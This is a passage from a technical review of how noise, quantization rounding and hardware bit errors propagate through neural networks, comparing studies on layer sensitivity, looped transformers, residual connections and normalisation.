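They conclude that engineers can suppress accumulation completely by choosing activation functions with slopes below 1, which they call an easy requirement to meet. This isn't sufficient for trained networks, where their own formula also multiplies the inherited variance by the number of incoming connections times the mean squared weight. For weights with a mean of zero, this factor is σ_w², so each layer multiplies the inherited variance by σ_w² times the mean squared slope, which is the χ of the previous section. A standard sigmoid's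 slope is at most 1/4, but the variance can still grow if σ_w² is above 16. With 200 incoming connections, this takes a typical weight of only about 0.28.

Semenova and colleagues also trained one network to recognise digits, another to recognise items of clothing, and a third to predict the next value of a chaotic time series. They ran each input repeatedly under noise and compared the signal-to-noise ratio at the output with the ratio predicted by their formula, which used only the statistics of the weights, the biases and the input data. The two agreed very well. But all three networks had just two hidden layers, so the test supports the variance formula but provides little evidence about whether noise levels off in deep trained networks.

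Training can reduce the effect of noise common to a whole layer. Such noise passes undiminished through a network that only averages, but if a neuron has both positive and negative incoming weights, noise that reaches all its inputs at once largely cancels in the sum.

### Rounding errors in language models

Most language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of similar blocks. Quantizing a trained model's weights (storing them with fewer bits) makes each block add its own rounding errors.

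In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhou, Cao and colleagues measured how these errors accumulate in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to 3 bits with GPTQ, which uses sample text to choose rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible. They kept the activations at full precision.

For every block, the clean output is compared with the outputs of two mixed computations. Running the full-precision block on the perturbed activations shows what happens to the inherited error, and running the quantized block on the clean activations shows the new error. These two parts don't quite add up to the total error, because the quantized block makes a different error on perturbed activations than on clean ones. The remainder is a third part, the interaction.

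Zhou and colleagues expressed each error as a noise-to-signal ratio, its squared length divided by the squared length of the clean activations. If Rₗ is this ratio for the error entering block l, then

Rₗ₊₁ = GₗRₗ + Qₗ + Dₗ

Here Qₗ is the new error, and Dₗ contains the interaction and any overlap between the parts. The gain Gₗ is the factor by which the block changes the inherited ratio. Gₗ is a ratio of squares, so it corresponds to the square of a layer gain. It can fall below 1 if the clean signal grows, even if the error does not shrink.

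Inherited error made up most of the total error in the early, middle and late thirds of the models. New error was noticeable in the early blocks but contributed less in later ones. In the smaller models, the gain stayed above 1 through much of the middle, while the larger models mostly preserved the inherited error or reduced it slightly, apart from isolated peaks. New error also tended to be smaller in larger models, though it did not fall with every increase in size.

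Small differences in gain have a large effect over many blocks. Suppose each of 28 blocks adds new noise with 0.01 times the signal's energy. The final noise-to-signal ratio is 0.15 with a gain of 0.95, 0.28 with a gain of 1, and 1.34 with a gain of 1.1, at which point the noise has more energy than the signal.

These differences are consistent with the models' accuracy after rounding. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy each model kept, averaged over commonsense, knowledge and reasoning tasks.

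| Qwen3 model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 billion | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

Larger models clearly tolerate 3-bit weights better, but the measured gains may not fully explain why. Zhou and colleagues calculated the gains from the total energy in a block's output, which a few very active channels can dominate. In a separate test, they checked whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicted which of two differently sized models kept more of its accuracy. A ratio pooled over all layers and channels predicted this correctly in 47.7% of pairs, no better than guessing, while ratios for typical channels did so in 88% to 89%. The median channel's noise-to-signal ratio is also lower in the larger models, but Zhou and colleagues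 don't report gains for typical channels.

The size of the new error depends on how large the rounding error is relative to the weights, how strongly the activations line up with the original weights, and how strongly they line up with the rounding errors. Using fewer bits mainly increases the first. The other two depend on the input text, so the same rounded weights can do more harm on one task than on another. Among encyclopedia articles, a commonsense test and school mathematics problems, the mathematics problems had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, mainly because their activations lined up more with the rounding errors.

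A method that rounds one layer at a time can take the inherited error into account. Suppose layer 2 of the three-layer chain inherits an error that has grown to 0.02, and rounding its weight can add an error of either +0.01 or −0.015. The second option gives a smaller total error, 0.005 rather than 0.03, because it partly cancels the inherited error, even though the first adds less error on its own. Tarawneh credits Arai and Ichikawa (2025) with making this propagation between layers explicit in layer-by-layer quantization.

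### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same stack of blocks several times, which adds depth without adding weights. In *LoopQ*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive essentially the same recursion as Hu and colleagues, but for whole loops instead of single layers. The error after a loop is at most the inherited error times the loop's worst-case gain, plus the new error from that loop.

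One of the test models, Ouro 1.4B, runs through its 24 layers four times, so an early error can pass through almost 96 layers. After conventional quantization to 4 bits, the error grew from loop to loop, with spikes near the transitions between loops. Error growth in a stack of identical layers can come close to the worst case, as described in the previous section, but growth in a looped model is less extreme because the activations change between loops, and the Jacobians change with them.

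Inherited error is only part of the problem. The same block receives activations of different sizes in different loops, so a rounding grid that suits one loop may be too coarse for another or cut off its largest values. Fang and colleagues compared several remedies on a version of Ouro 1.4B with 4-bit weights and activations:

| Version of the model | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 64.1% |
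| Best conventional quantization in the comparison | 25.6% |
| Separate activation scales for each loop, no other remedy | 38.5% |
| LoopQ without corrections between loops | 57.5% |
| Full LoopQ | 59.0% |
| Separately quantized copy of the stack for each loop | 61.4% |

Conventional quantization left the model at about the level of guessing. Quantizing a separate copy for each loop recovered most of the loss, even though errors still passed through all 96 layers, so depth alone can't explain the collapse. Correcting the activations between loops added only 1.5 points once the other remedies were in place. Separate copies also avoid repeating the same weight errors in every loop. Repeated errors may reinforce each other in a way that independent errors don't, and the comparison can't separate this effect from that of poorly fitting quantization grids.

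In *LoopQuant*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the new error in each loop into the error the loop would make on clean activations and the extra error caused by drift from earlier loops. Hu and colleagues left this extra error in their remainder, and Zhou and colleagues called it the interaction. Zhao and colleagues also measured whether lowering the precision of two loops together does more damage than the sum of lowering each alone, and used the results to choose which loops keep 8-bit activations. On the larger Ouro model (2.6 billion parameters), LoopQuant with 4-bit activations outperformed all the competing methods with 8-bit activations.

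### Do new errors cancel inherited ones?

Whether errors add in full, add in squares, or partly cancel depends on the angle between the inherited and the new error. If P is the inherited error after passing through a layer and C is the new error, the squared length of their sum is

‖P + C‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖C‖² + 2P·C

The last term is positive if the errors point in similar directions and negative if they partly cancel. If the errors are unrelated, the term is close to zero in a wide network, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03.

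Tarawneh reports that Chen and colleagues (2026) found that errors partly cancel in pretrained language models. Chen and colleagues call this counteraction and consider it one reason why quantization works so well without retraining. Tarawneh looked for the same mechanism, didn't find it, and concludes that cancellation does not determine how much noise a network can tolerate. In Tarawneh's convolutional networks and image transformers, quantization error was up to about 1.5 times as harmful as independent random noise of the same size, measured at the point where accuracy had fallen halfway to chance.

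The two findings may both be right, since they come from different networks and cancellation could depend on how the weights are rounded. Plain rounding ignores the inherited error, so there is no obvious reason to expect the new error to oppose it. A method that adjusts each layer to bring its output back towards the clean output would produce cancellation, as in the example where layer 2's new error was set to −0.015.

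Zhou and colleagues' measurements offer some indirect evidence against strong cancellation, although the researchers don't draw this conclusion. They calculated the build-up from the gains and new errors alone, without Dₗ, the term that contains the overlap, and the result closely matched the observed noise. If the inherited error had ten times the energy of the new one, a cosine of −0.3 between them would remove about 17% of the combined energy in a single block. After several such blocks, a calculation without the overlap would give far too much noise. But Dₗ also contains the energy of the interaction, which is never negative and could mask some cancellation. Calculating the angle between P and C at each block would test for cancellation more directly, and the mixed computations that Zhou and colleagues ran already produce both vectors.

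## Are the early layers of a trained network more sensitive than the late ones?

If errors grow on their way to the output, an error should do more harm the earlier it enters. Raghu and colleagues drew that conclusion from their theorem on curve lengths, but the corrected theorem no longer implies it for ordinary weights. Experiments on trained networks disagree. Some found the early layers more sensitive, some found the late layers more sensitive, and some saw no clear trend. The experiments also used very different kinds of error.

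### Noise in the weights

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise with a magnitude of 0.25 in the first layer reduced accuracy by 70 percentage points. The same noise in the fifth layer reduced it by barely 2 points. The pattern was the same for many initial weight scales.

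This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that errors grow exponentially. If accuracy fell in proportion to the error, the two figures would imply a gain of about 2.4 per layer. But a small error changes hardly any labels, and a large one can't push accuracy much below chance, so accuracy is a poor measure of how errors grow.

The comparison also depends on how large the weights are. With 3 × 3 filters, a first-layer neuron has 27 incoming connections, one for each of three colours at nine positions. A later neuron that reads 64 channels has 576. He initialisation would give these neurons typical weights of 0.27 and 0.06. If the noise had the same absolute size in both layers, it was about as large as a typical weight in the first layer and four times as large as a typical weight in the later one. That would bias the test against the late layer, which was still far more robust.

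In a second experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained just one hidden layer of a network to classify handwritten digits, leaving the other layers frozen at their random initial weights. The network performed better when the trained layer was earlier. This suggests that early layers matter more for learning, but a layer can be important to train well and still tolerate small errors.

### Noise in the activations of small networks

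Maksimov and colleagues injected noise into the activations instead. They trained fully connected sigmoid networks on handwritten digits, then added noise to one hidden layer at a time and averaged the accuracy over ten runs through the test images. With 20 neurons per layer, accuracy without noise was 94.3% for two hidden layers and 93.8% for three. The three-layer network's accuracy was 87.6% with 10 neurons per layer, 95.3% with 30, and 97.5% with layers of 350, 250 and 200.

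When the noise entered after the activation function, the first hidden layer was the most vulnerable in every network, for both additive and multiplicative noise. Wider networks tolerated more noise, as expected if each neuron averages over more noisy inputs, but the ranking of the layers by vulnerability stayed the same.

As in the network with one hidden layer, noise did less harm before the activation function than after it, whichever layer it entered. Moving the noise from one side to the other left the order of the layers unchanged when the noise was multiplicative, but changed it when the noise was additive. The ranking of the layers can therefore depend on which side of the sigmoid the noise enters, even when the network and its weights are the same.

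### Does the weights' growth factor explain the order?

Maksimov and colleagues explain the greater harm from early noise by arguing that noise grows if Nη is above 1 for all the later weight matrices. Nη is the factor from the previous section's variance formula, the number of incoming connections N times the mean squared weight η. It was above 1 for all the later matrices in every network they tested.

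However, this criterion leaves out the sigmoid, which multiplies the variance of a small error by at most 1/16, so the threshold between hidden layers is 16 rather than 1. The last weight matrix is an exception because it produces the logits, which don't pass through a sigmoid. But noise from every hidden layer passes through that matrix, so in this formula it doesn't make one hidden layer more sensitive than another.

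| Hidden layers | Step | Nη | Largest possible change in variance, Nη/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | First to second | 17.3 | 1.08 |
| 20, 20, 20 | First to second | 13.3 | 0.83 |
| 20, 20, 20 | Second to third | 17.0 | 1.06 |
| 350, 250, 200 | First to second | 8.9 | 0.56 |
| 350, 250, 200 | Second to third | 5.1 | 0.32 |

Even these limits require every neuron to be at the steepest point of the sigmoid. A neuron with an activation of 0.88 has a slope of about 0.105, so it passes on 1.1% of the variance rather than 6.3%. In the widest network, small noise from the first hidden layer should reach the logits with at most 18% of the variance of equal noise from the third. But the first layer was still the most vulnerable in that network, so the criterion can't explain the vulnerability.

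One possible reason is that training aligned each layer with the next, so that noise grows more than the product of the averages suggests.

The other explanation is that noise strong enough to change many predictions is no longer small. In the network with three layers of 20 neurons, additive noise with D = 0.1 in the first hidden layer typically shifts the sums in the second by 1.6, enough to move an activation from 0.5 to 0.83. Noise this strong pulls the average activation of a saturated neuron back towards 0.5, which weakens the signal and blurs it. Noise in the last hidden layer blurs the logits but leaves their averages unchanged. Measuring the variance of the logits under very weak noise would separate the two explanations, because only alignment would still affect it.

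Two networks with the same design can also respond very differently to noise. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (Kolesnikov and Semenova, 2025) compares two small networks with test accuracies of 92.3% and 92.1%. Under correlated noise in the convolutional layer, their output variance differed by orders of magnitude. A ranking of layers from a single training run is therefore weak evidence. Maksimov and colleagues trained several networks of each shape in their width comparison and report essentially identical results.

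### Why noise can fade in a deep classifier

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found that when they added noise at one layer of a trained network, the relative error shrank rapidly through the later layers. They wanted to explain why networks with more weights than training examples still classify new images correctly, and their argument relies on trained networks being insensitive to noise. They trained VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10 to a validation accuracy of 92.5%, then added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, scaled to 10% of the length of the clean input.

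Noise fades relative to the signal if a layer stretches the clean activations more than it stretches a random direction. Suppose a layer has n inputs and a weight matrix W. On average, it multiplies the squared length of random noise by ‖W‖_F²/n, where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of all the squared weights. It multiplies the squared length of the clean activations h by ‖Wh‖²/‖h‖². The relative error therefore changes by a factor of

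‖W‖_F ‖h‖ / (√n ‖Wh‖)

The layer in the earlier example doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The sum of its squared weights is 4.25, so it multiplies the squared length of random noise by half that, 2.125, on average. If the signal lies along the first coordinate, its squared length grows fourfold and the relative error falls to 73% of its original size. If the signal lies along the second coordinate, the relative error nearly triples.

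Arora and colleagues define the layer cushion μ as the smallest value of

‖Wh‖ / (‖W‖_F ‖h‖)

over all training images. A layer that treats the signal no better than noise has a ratio of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs. A cushion of 0.3 would mean that the layer cuts the relative error to a third or less on every training image. The cushion can never exceed 1, so a single layer can reduce the relative error at most by a factor of √n.

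The interlayer cushion makes the same comparison over several layers by replacing W with their combined Jacobian. In a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobian times the clean activations gives exactly the clean activations at the later layer, so the interlayer cushion compares how much these layers together scale the signal with how much they scale small random noise. In the trained VGG-19, Arora and colleagues found that it reached the break-even value for every starting layer except the first, so small noise entering at any other layer should not, on average, grow relative to the signal.

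Training produces much of this protection. The trained network's layer cushions were far larger than a random network's, especially from the eighth layer on. Arora and colleagues also trained two copies of the smaller AlexNet, one with correct labels and one with randomly shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the one trained on correct labels had larger cushions. A network trained on real images can learn to stretch the directions in which those images differ.

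If relative noise fades, 10% noise in an early layer should be smaller at the output than 10% noise in a late one. This seems to contradict the greater sensitivity of early weights, but the same work also contains evidence that early weights need more precision. Arora and colleagues used the cushions to estimate how many parameters each layer needs. The estimate was 95% of the actual number for the first layer, 3% for the ninth, and about 1% for the twelfth and fifteenth. For the fourth and sixth layers it was several times the actual number, so the bound implies no saving there. The calculation ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing layers.

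### Resetting a whole layer

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) made a much larger change in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They trained image classifiers, replaced all the weights of one layer, and measured accuracy without retraining. In one version they restored the layer's initial random weights. In the other they drew new ones from the same distribution.

Zhang and colleagues first tested a network with three hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, trained to classify handwritten digits. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to the weights it had before training severely reduced accuracy only for the first layer, and had almost no effect for the later ones. They call a layer critical if this reset hurts performance and ambient if it doesn't.

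The two kinds of reset have such different effects because a layer's trained weights are its initial weights plus whatever it learned. Restoring the initial weights removes only the learned part and keeps the random features that the rest of the network has adapted to. Fresh weights replace those features too. But the distance a layer's weights moved during training did not clearly predict whether the layer was critical.

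Making the layers wider made the later ones more robust. The effect of width was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder than recognizing digits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large network on an easy task can do most of the learning in its first layer and use the others as random projections. VGG networks, like the fully connected ones, had sensitive early layers and robust late layers.

Residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its output to its input, did not show this pattern. Critical layers appeared throughout the network. ResNets process the image in several stages of decreasing resolution. The first block of a stage changes the shape of the activations and tended to be critical, while many of the other blocks tolerated even fresh random weights. The table gives the average error rate after resetting one block to its initial weights, excluding the first block of each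 stage.

| Network | Data | Error rate, intact | Error rate, one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder. More of the blocks were sensitive in networks trained on it, especially the smaller ones. These ResNets had no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, but Zhang and colleagues found that the differences between layers remained pronounced when they added it.

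An ambient layer may still be necessary. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the layers after the first to their initial weights in a fully connected network with five hidden layers, performance collapsed, although each of those layers could be reset alone. Resetting every other layer worked much better, so about half of the layers could be reset together. Testing one layer at a time can therefore miss a function that several layers share, and ablation has the same problem.

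For plain networks, this supports the view that early layers matter more. But resetting a layer removes everything it has learned, and layers learn different amounts, so the test doesn't compare errors of equal size.

### Bit errors in hardware

Hardware faults produce another kind of error. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated chips that run image classifiers and flipped one bit during each run. They injected 3,000 faults for each storage element in the chip's arithmetic units and measured how often the predicted label changed.

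The label flip rate depended heavily on the number format. For AlexNet, it was 7.19% with 32-bit fixed-point numbers that use 21 bits for the integer part. Using only 5 integer bits reduced it about 240-fold. With standard 32-bit floating point, it was 0.38%. A format with a smaller range limits how far a flipped high-order bit can move an activation. Flips in the low-order bits almost never changed a prediction.

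With 16-bit floating-point numbers, the pattern across layers was the opposite of what Raghu and colleagues had found. In AlexNet and the similar CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers rarely changed the prediction, while faults in the later layers changed it more often. The last, fully connected layers were among the most vulnerable.

But the layers of these networks differ in more than position. Only the first two end with local response normalisation, which scales each activation according to the size of its neighbours and so shrinks very large errors. When Li and colleagues injected faults into the first layer, the distance between the clean and faulty activations fell sharply by the second layer in AlexNet and CaffeNet, but stayed roughly level in NiN and ConvNet, which lack this normalisation.

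The fully connected layers at the end also differ, because an error there spreads at once to every neuron in the next layer or acts directly on the scores. The cleanest test is therefore NiN, which has twelve convolutional layers, no such normalisation and no fully connected layers. Its label flip rate was fairly flat across all twelve.

The normal size of the activations also varies between layers. In AlexNet, values ranged from about −692 to 663 in the first layer but only from −6 to 16 in the last, so an error of 100 that would be unremarkable in the first layer is far outside the normal range in the last. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for the higher label flip rates after the normalised layers. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because ConvNet's fully connected layers were the most vulnerable even though the range widened from about ±1.4 in the first layer to between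 −9 and 12 in the last.

Early errors did cause more changes in AlexNet's final activations. Li and colleagues compared these bit by bit with those of a fault-free run, and the error rate fell from 19.4% for faults in the first convolutional layer to 1.6% for faults in the fifth. Most of these changes were too small to affect the prediction. The early layers would therefore look more sensitive if we counted changed values, even though faults in the late layers change more labels.

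*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective with almost the same title as the original paper, says that faults in later layers are more dangerous because they are more likely to reach the output. The bit-by-bit comparison doesn't support that reason for the convolutional layers. Number size, normalisation and layer type explain the original results better.

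### Newer vision models

Recent experiments on larger models haven't produced a single pattern either. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping the signs of a few weights was disproportionately damaging in the early layers of many image classifiers. Flipping a sign changes a weight by twice its own size, so this is a relative error. But the weights were chosen to do harm, so the result is only weak evidence about random errors.

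Diffusion models, which generate pictures or video by removing noise in many steps, now often use transformers. In an image-generating transformer, *DRIFT* (2026) found that the first block was markedly less robust to injected errors than the middle and deep blocks. The embedding layers, which prepare information for the blocks, were about as sensitive as the blocks or more so, despite having far fewer parameters. Their sensitivity probably has more to do with reuse than with errors growing over depth, since every block uses the embeddings at every generation step.

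In the video model Latte, by contrast, the position of a block hardly mattered. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) reports that flipping two bits in the stored weights lowered average quality scores by 4.8% to 7.3%, depending on the block. The paper contrasts this with older convolutional networks, citing Li and colleagues for the claim that earlier layers were more vulnerable. But Li and colleagues' label flip rates show no such trend, so the contrast is smaller than it seems.

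Bit position still matters in current models. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) found that flips in the low-order bits had very little effect on the accuracy of three families of image transformers. If a test mixes harmless and catastrophic flips, the few catastrophic ones dominate the average and make a modest difference between layers hard to detect.

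*GoldenTransformer* (2025) shows the opposite difficulty with GPT-2, an older language model. The experiment flipped bits only in the fractional part of floating-point numbers, where a flip changes a number by at most half its value. Among the first ten layers, flips made text prediction significantly worse only in the layer with index 7. If each layer has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests will produce at least one about 40% of the time, so this result is not good evidence that the layer is unusually sensitive.

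### Which kind of error, and in which network?

The results look less contradictory when we compare what each experiment changed.

| Experiment | Changed values | Size of the error | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Weights | Same magnitude in each layer | Plain convolutional | First layer far more sensitive |
| Maksimov and colleagues | Activations | Absolute or proportional to each value | Small sigmoid | Early layers more sensitive, except for additive noise before the sigmoid |
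| Arora and colleagues | Activations | 10% of the layer's input | VGG-19 | Relative error fades with depth |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | Everything the layer learned | Fully connected, VGG and ResNet | Early layers critical in plain networks, spread out in ResNets |
| Li and colleagues (2017) | Values during computation | Absolute, limited by the number format | Convolutional | Flat in NiN, higher in late layers of AlexNet |
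| *DRIFT* | Values inside a block | Hardware faults | Image diffusion transformer | First block and embeddings more sensitive |
| *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* | Weights | Two flipped bits | Video diffusion transformer | Nearly equal |

An error of a given size does more relative damage where the normal values are smaller. If a network's activations shrink with depth, as in AlexNet, the late layers will look fragile for that reason alone. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's activations removes this effect, and the hidden layers of plain networks are then nearly equally sensitive, as the section on adversarial and random noise describes.

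In a fully connected layer, noise in the weights has a similar effect to noise in the activations. Independent noise of 10% in the incoming activations adds an error to the sums with an average squared length of 0.01‖W‖_F²‖h‖²/n. Independent noise in every weight, with 10% of the typical weight's size, adds exactly the same amount. So if relative noise in the activations fades, relative noise in the weights of the same layer should fade too.

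In a convolutional network, a weight error can have a very different effect from noise that is independent at each position. A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so an error in one of them affects all positions at once. Later filters and pooling layers combine many positions, which can average out independent noise but not an error that all positions share. In their proof, Arora and colleagues found that reusing one compressed filter everywhere created correlated errors that they couldn't handle in their analysis.

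This could explain why activation noise fades in VGG-19 while the first-layer weights are fragile in the network of Raghu and colleagues. An easy test would be to add activation noise that repeats at every position and check whether it still fades. But shared filters can't explain why noise in the early layers did more harm in the sigmoid networks of Maksimov and colleagues, because those networks are fully connected.

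## How do skip connections and normalisation change the growth?

In their resetting experiments, Zhang and colleagues found critical early layers in plain networks but not in residual networks. A residual block adds to its input instead of replacing it, and most residual networks also normalise their activations. Both features change how errors grow.

### The identity plus a Jacobian

A residual block computes

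hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

The first term is the skip connection, which copies the incoming activations. The second is the branch, a short stack of ordinary layers. If a small error arrives with the activations, the skip connection copies it and the branch adds its own response:

δₗ ≈ (I + Jₗ)δₗ₋₁

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and Jₗ is the Jacobian of the branch alone. Over two blocks the product is

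(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

Each term corresponds to one path through the network. The error can skip both branches, pass through one of them, or pass through both. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths.

Suppose a network has three blocks, each with one neuron and a branch with a slope of 0.2. An error grows by a factor of 1.2³ = 1.728. The path that skips every branch contributes 1, the three paths through one branch contribute 0.6, the three through two branches contribute 0.12, and the path through all three contributes 0.008. Without the skip connections, only that last path would exist, and the error would shrink to 0.008 of its original size. Skip connections therefore preserve errors as well as signals, and an error can shrink only if the branches partly cancel it.

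*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) measured how much paths of different lengths contribute to the gradient in a trained image classifier with 54 residual blocks. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 residual branches. But the gradient along a path fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches, so nearly all of the total gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which are only 0.45% of all paths. A small input error is multiplied by the same Jacobians as the gradient, so it should also reach the output mainly along short paths. Veit and colleagues estimated each length's contribution by multiplying the typical gradient of a path by the number of paths, which ignores cancellation. If the paths' contributions have random signs, their sum grows only with the square root of their number, and even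 shorter paths dominate.

Early errors may still grow more than late ones. Lagzi (2018), in *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics*, multiplied the I + J factors of a trained network with 15 layers of 1,064 sigmoid neurons. The determinant of the product was orders of magnitude larger when the product started at layer 4 than when it started at layer 10, and Lagzi concluded that early perturbations grow far more. However, the determinant is the product of the growth in all 1,064 directions, so growth of only 1% in each would make the determinant about 40,000 times larger. The typical error may therefore have grown very little.

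Lagzi also added noise to images of digits. When the noise had a maximum amplitude below 0.1, a plain network had less noise relative to the signal in its last hidden layer than the residual network did. But the residual network tolerated larger noise. It misclassified images only when the amplitude exceeded 0.5, while the plain network was already misclassifying them at 0.1.

### Deleting whole blocks

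Veit and colleagues also deleted single blocks from the trained 54-block network, leaving the skip connection in place. Most deletions had no noticeable effect on accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only deleting the blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a somewhat larger effect. A 66-block residual network trained on ImageNet was similarly robust, although deleting its resolution-reducing blocks had a larger effect. In a plain VGG network with 15 layers, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

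Deleting a block from a residual network does less damage than deleting a layer from a plain one. "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" attributes this to the number of paths through the network, since deleting a block leaves half of them intact while a plain network has only one. But the number of paths is a poor guide to the damage, because most of them contribute almost nothing. The size of the change to the activations may explain more. If a residual network's activations are the sum of 54 equally large, unrelated contributions, deleting one changes them by about 14%. Deleting a plain layer replaces its output with its input, which is an error of 141% if the two are unrelated and equally long. The experiment doesn't compare how errors of equal size grow in the two kinds of network.

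The error rate rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks or swapped their order. With 10 blocks deleted, it was around 20%, about three times the intact network's 6.1%, though they call this a slight drop in performance. Deleting 20 blocks did severe damage.

### How large should each branch be?

The size of the branches also determines how fast errors grow. Many designs multiply each branch by a branch scale s:

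hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + s·Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Hayou, Clerico and colleagues (2020), in *Stable ResNet*, analysed very wide random networks with ReLU branches. Random weights turn an error in a random direction, so the branch's response is on average perpendicular to the error itself and their squared lengths add. Each block therefore multiplies the squared length by

1 + s²σ_w²/2

With He initialisation (σ_w² = 2) and s = 1, the squared length doubles at every block. With s = 1/√D in a network of D blocks, it grows by a total factor of (1 + 1/D)ᴰ, which stays below e ≈ 2.72 at any depth, so the error's length grows by at most a factor of about 1.65. Hayou and colleagues prove that the gradients of such networks stay bounded if the sum of the squared branch scales is bounded.

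Without biases, the clean signal grows by the same factor as the error, so a small error stays the same fraction of the signal on average, even in the unscaled network (s = 1). Larger differences shrink relative to the signal. Hayou and colleagues found that in the unscaled network, the relative distance between any two inputs falls at least as fast as 1/D. With s = 1/√D, the inputs remain distinguishable at any depth.

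The calculation changes if the branch's response tends to point the same way as the error. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) gives the general formula for adding a branch to the signal, and the same geometry applies to an error. If the response is α times as long as the error and c is the cosine between them, the squared length grows by

1 + α² + 2αc

When c is zero, only the middle term contributes to the growth, and scaling the branches by 1/√D is enough to keep it bounded as D increases. When c is positive at every block, the last term also accumulates, so the scale must shrink in proportion to 1/D. The table shows how much an error's length grows over 64 blocks, assuming each branch's response before scaling is as long as the error.

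| Branch scale | Response unrelated to the error | Cosine of 0.5 at every block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 billion | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1/√64 | 1.6 | 67 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 | 1.7 |

Proposals for the best scale differ largely because they treat alignment differently. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives 1/D from a bound that adds the lengths of all branches, as if they pointed the same way. *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* (2023) calculates the scale that best carries differences between inputs through the network. It finds that this scale depends strongly on depth and only weakly on other settings, which explains why 1/√D recurs.

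Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, tested both. They derive 1/D by counting paths: the number of paths through k branches grows like Dᵏ, and a scale of 1/D turns each of these sums into an average. This again assumes that the contributions don't cancel. They then trained convolutional residual networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the test accuracy:

| Branch scale | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
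|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 1, no normalisation | 85.2% | Training failed | Training failed |
| 1/√D, no normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| 1/D, no normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |

The larger scale of 1/√D was clearly better in deep networks, which suggests that alignment was too weak to make it unstable. The 1,000-block networks had half as many channels to save memory, so their lower accuracy may be partly due to their smaller width. Dherin and Munn did not add noise to these networks, so the table shows which scales allow training but not which make the network most robust.

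### What normalisation does to an error

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation σ. It also divides a small error in the vector by the same σ. If the signal and error are both ten times too large, normalisation returns them to normal size, but the error remains the same fraction of the signal.

Layer normalisation removes errors that add the same amount to every activation or multiply them all by the same factor. In a layer with 1,000 activations, these are only two of 1,000 independent directions, so a random error loses about 0.2% of its energy. Layer normalisation therefore prevents the activations from exploding but removes very little random noise. During training, batch normalisation calculates the mean and standard deviation of each channel over a batch of images. After training, it uses fixed averages of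 these values, so it doesn't cancel even an error in overall size.

In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, Yu and Tomasi (2019) calculated interlayer cushions for blocks with batch normalisation in two 20-layer networks. An interlayer cushion compares how much a stretch of layers scales the signal with how much it scales noise. The average was 0.20 for a residual block and 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the matching plain block. They conclude that skip connections make a network much more stable.

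In their version of the formula, a block that treats signal and noise alike scores 1. Taken literally, the plain block's score would mean that it favours noise over signal by a factor of almost four million, which is hard to believe of a working classifier. The score is also close to the rounding precision of 32-bit numbers, about 10⁻⁷. It may be this low because batch normalisation recalculated its statistics during the measurement. Rescaling the plain block's input would then leave its output unchanged, so the true cushion would be zero and the reported value would be rounding error. The residual block would avoid this because its skip connection copies the input.

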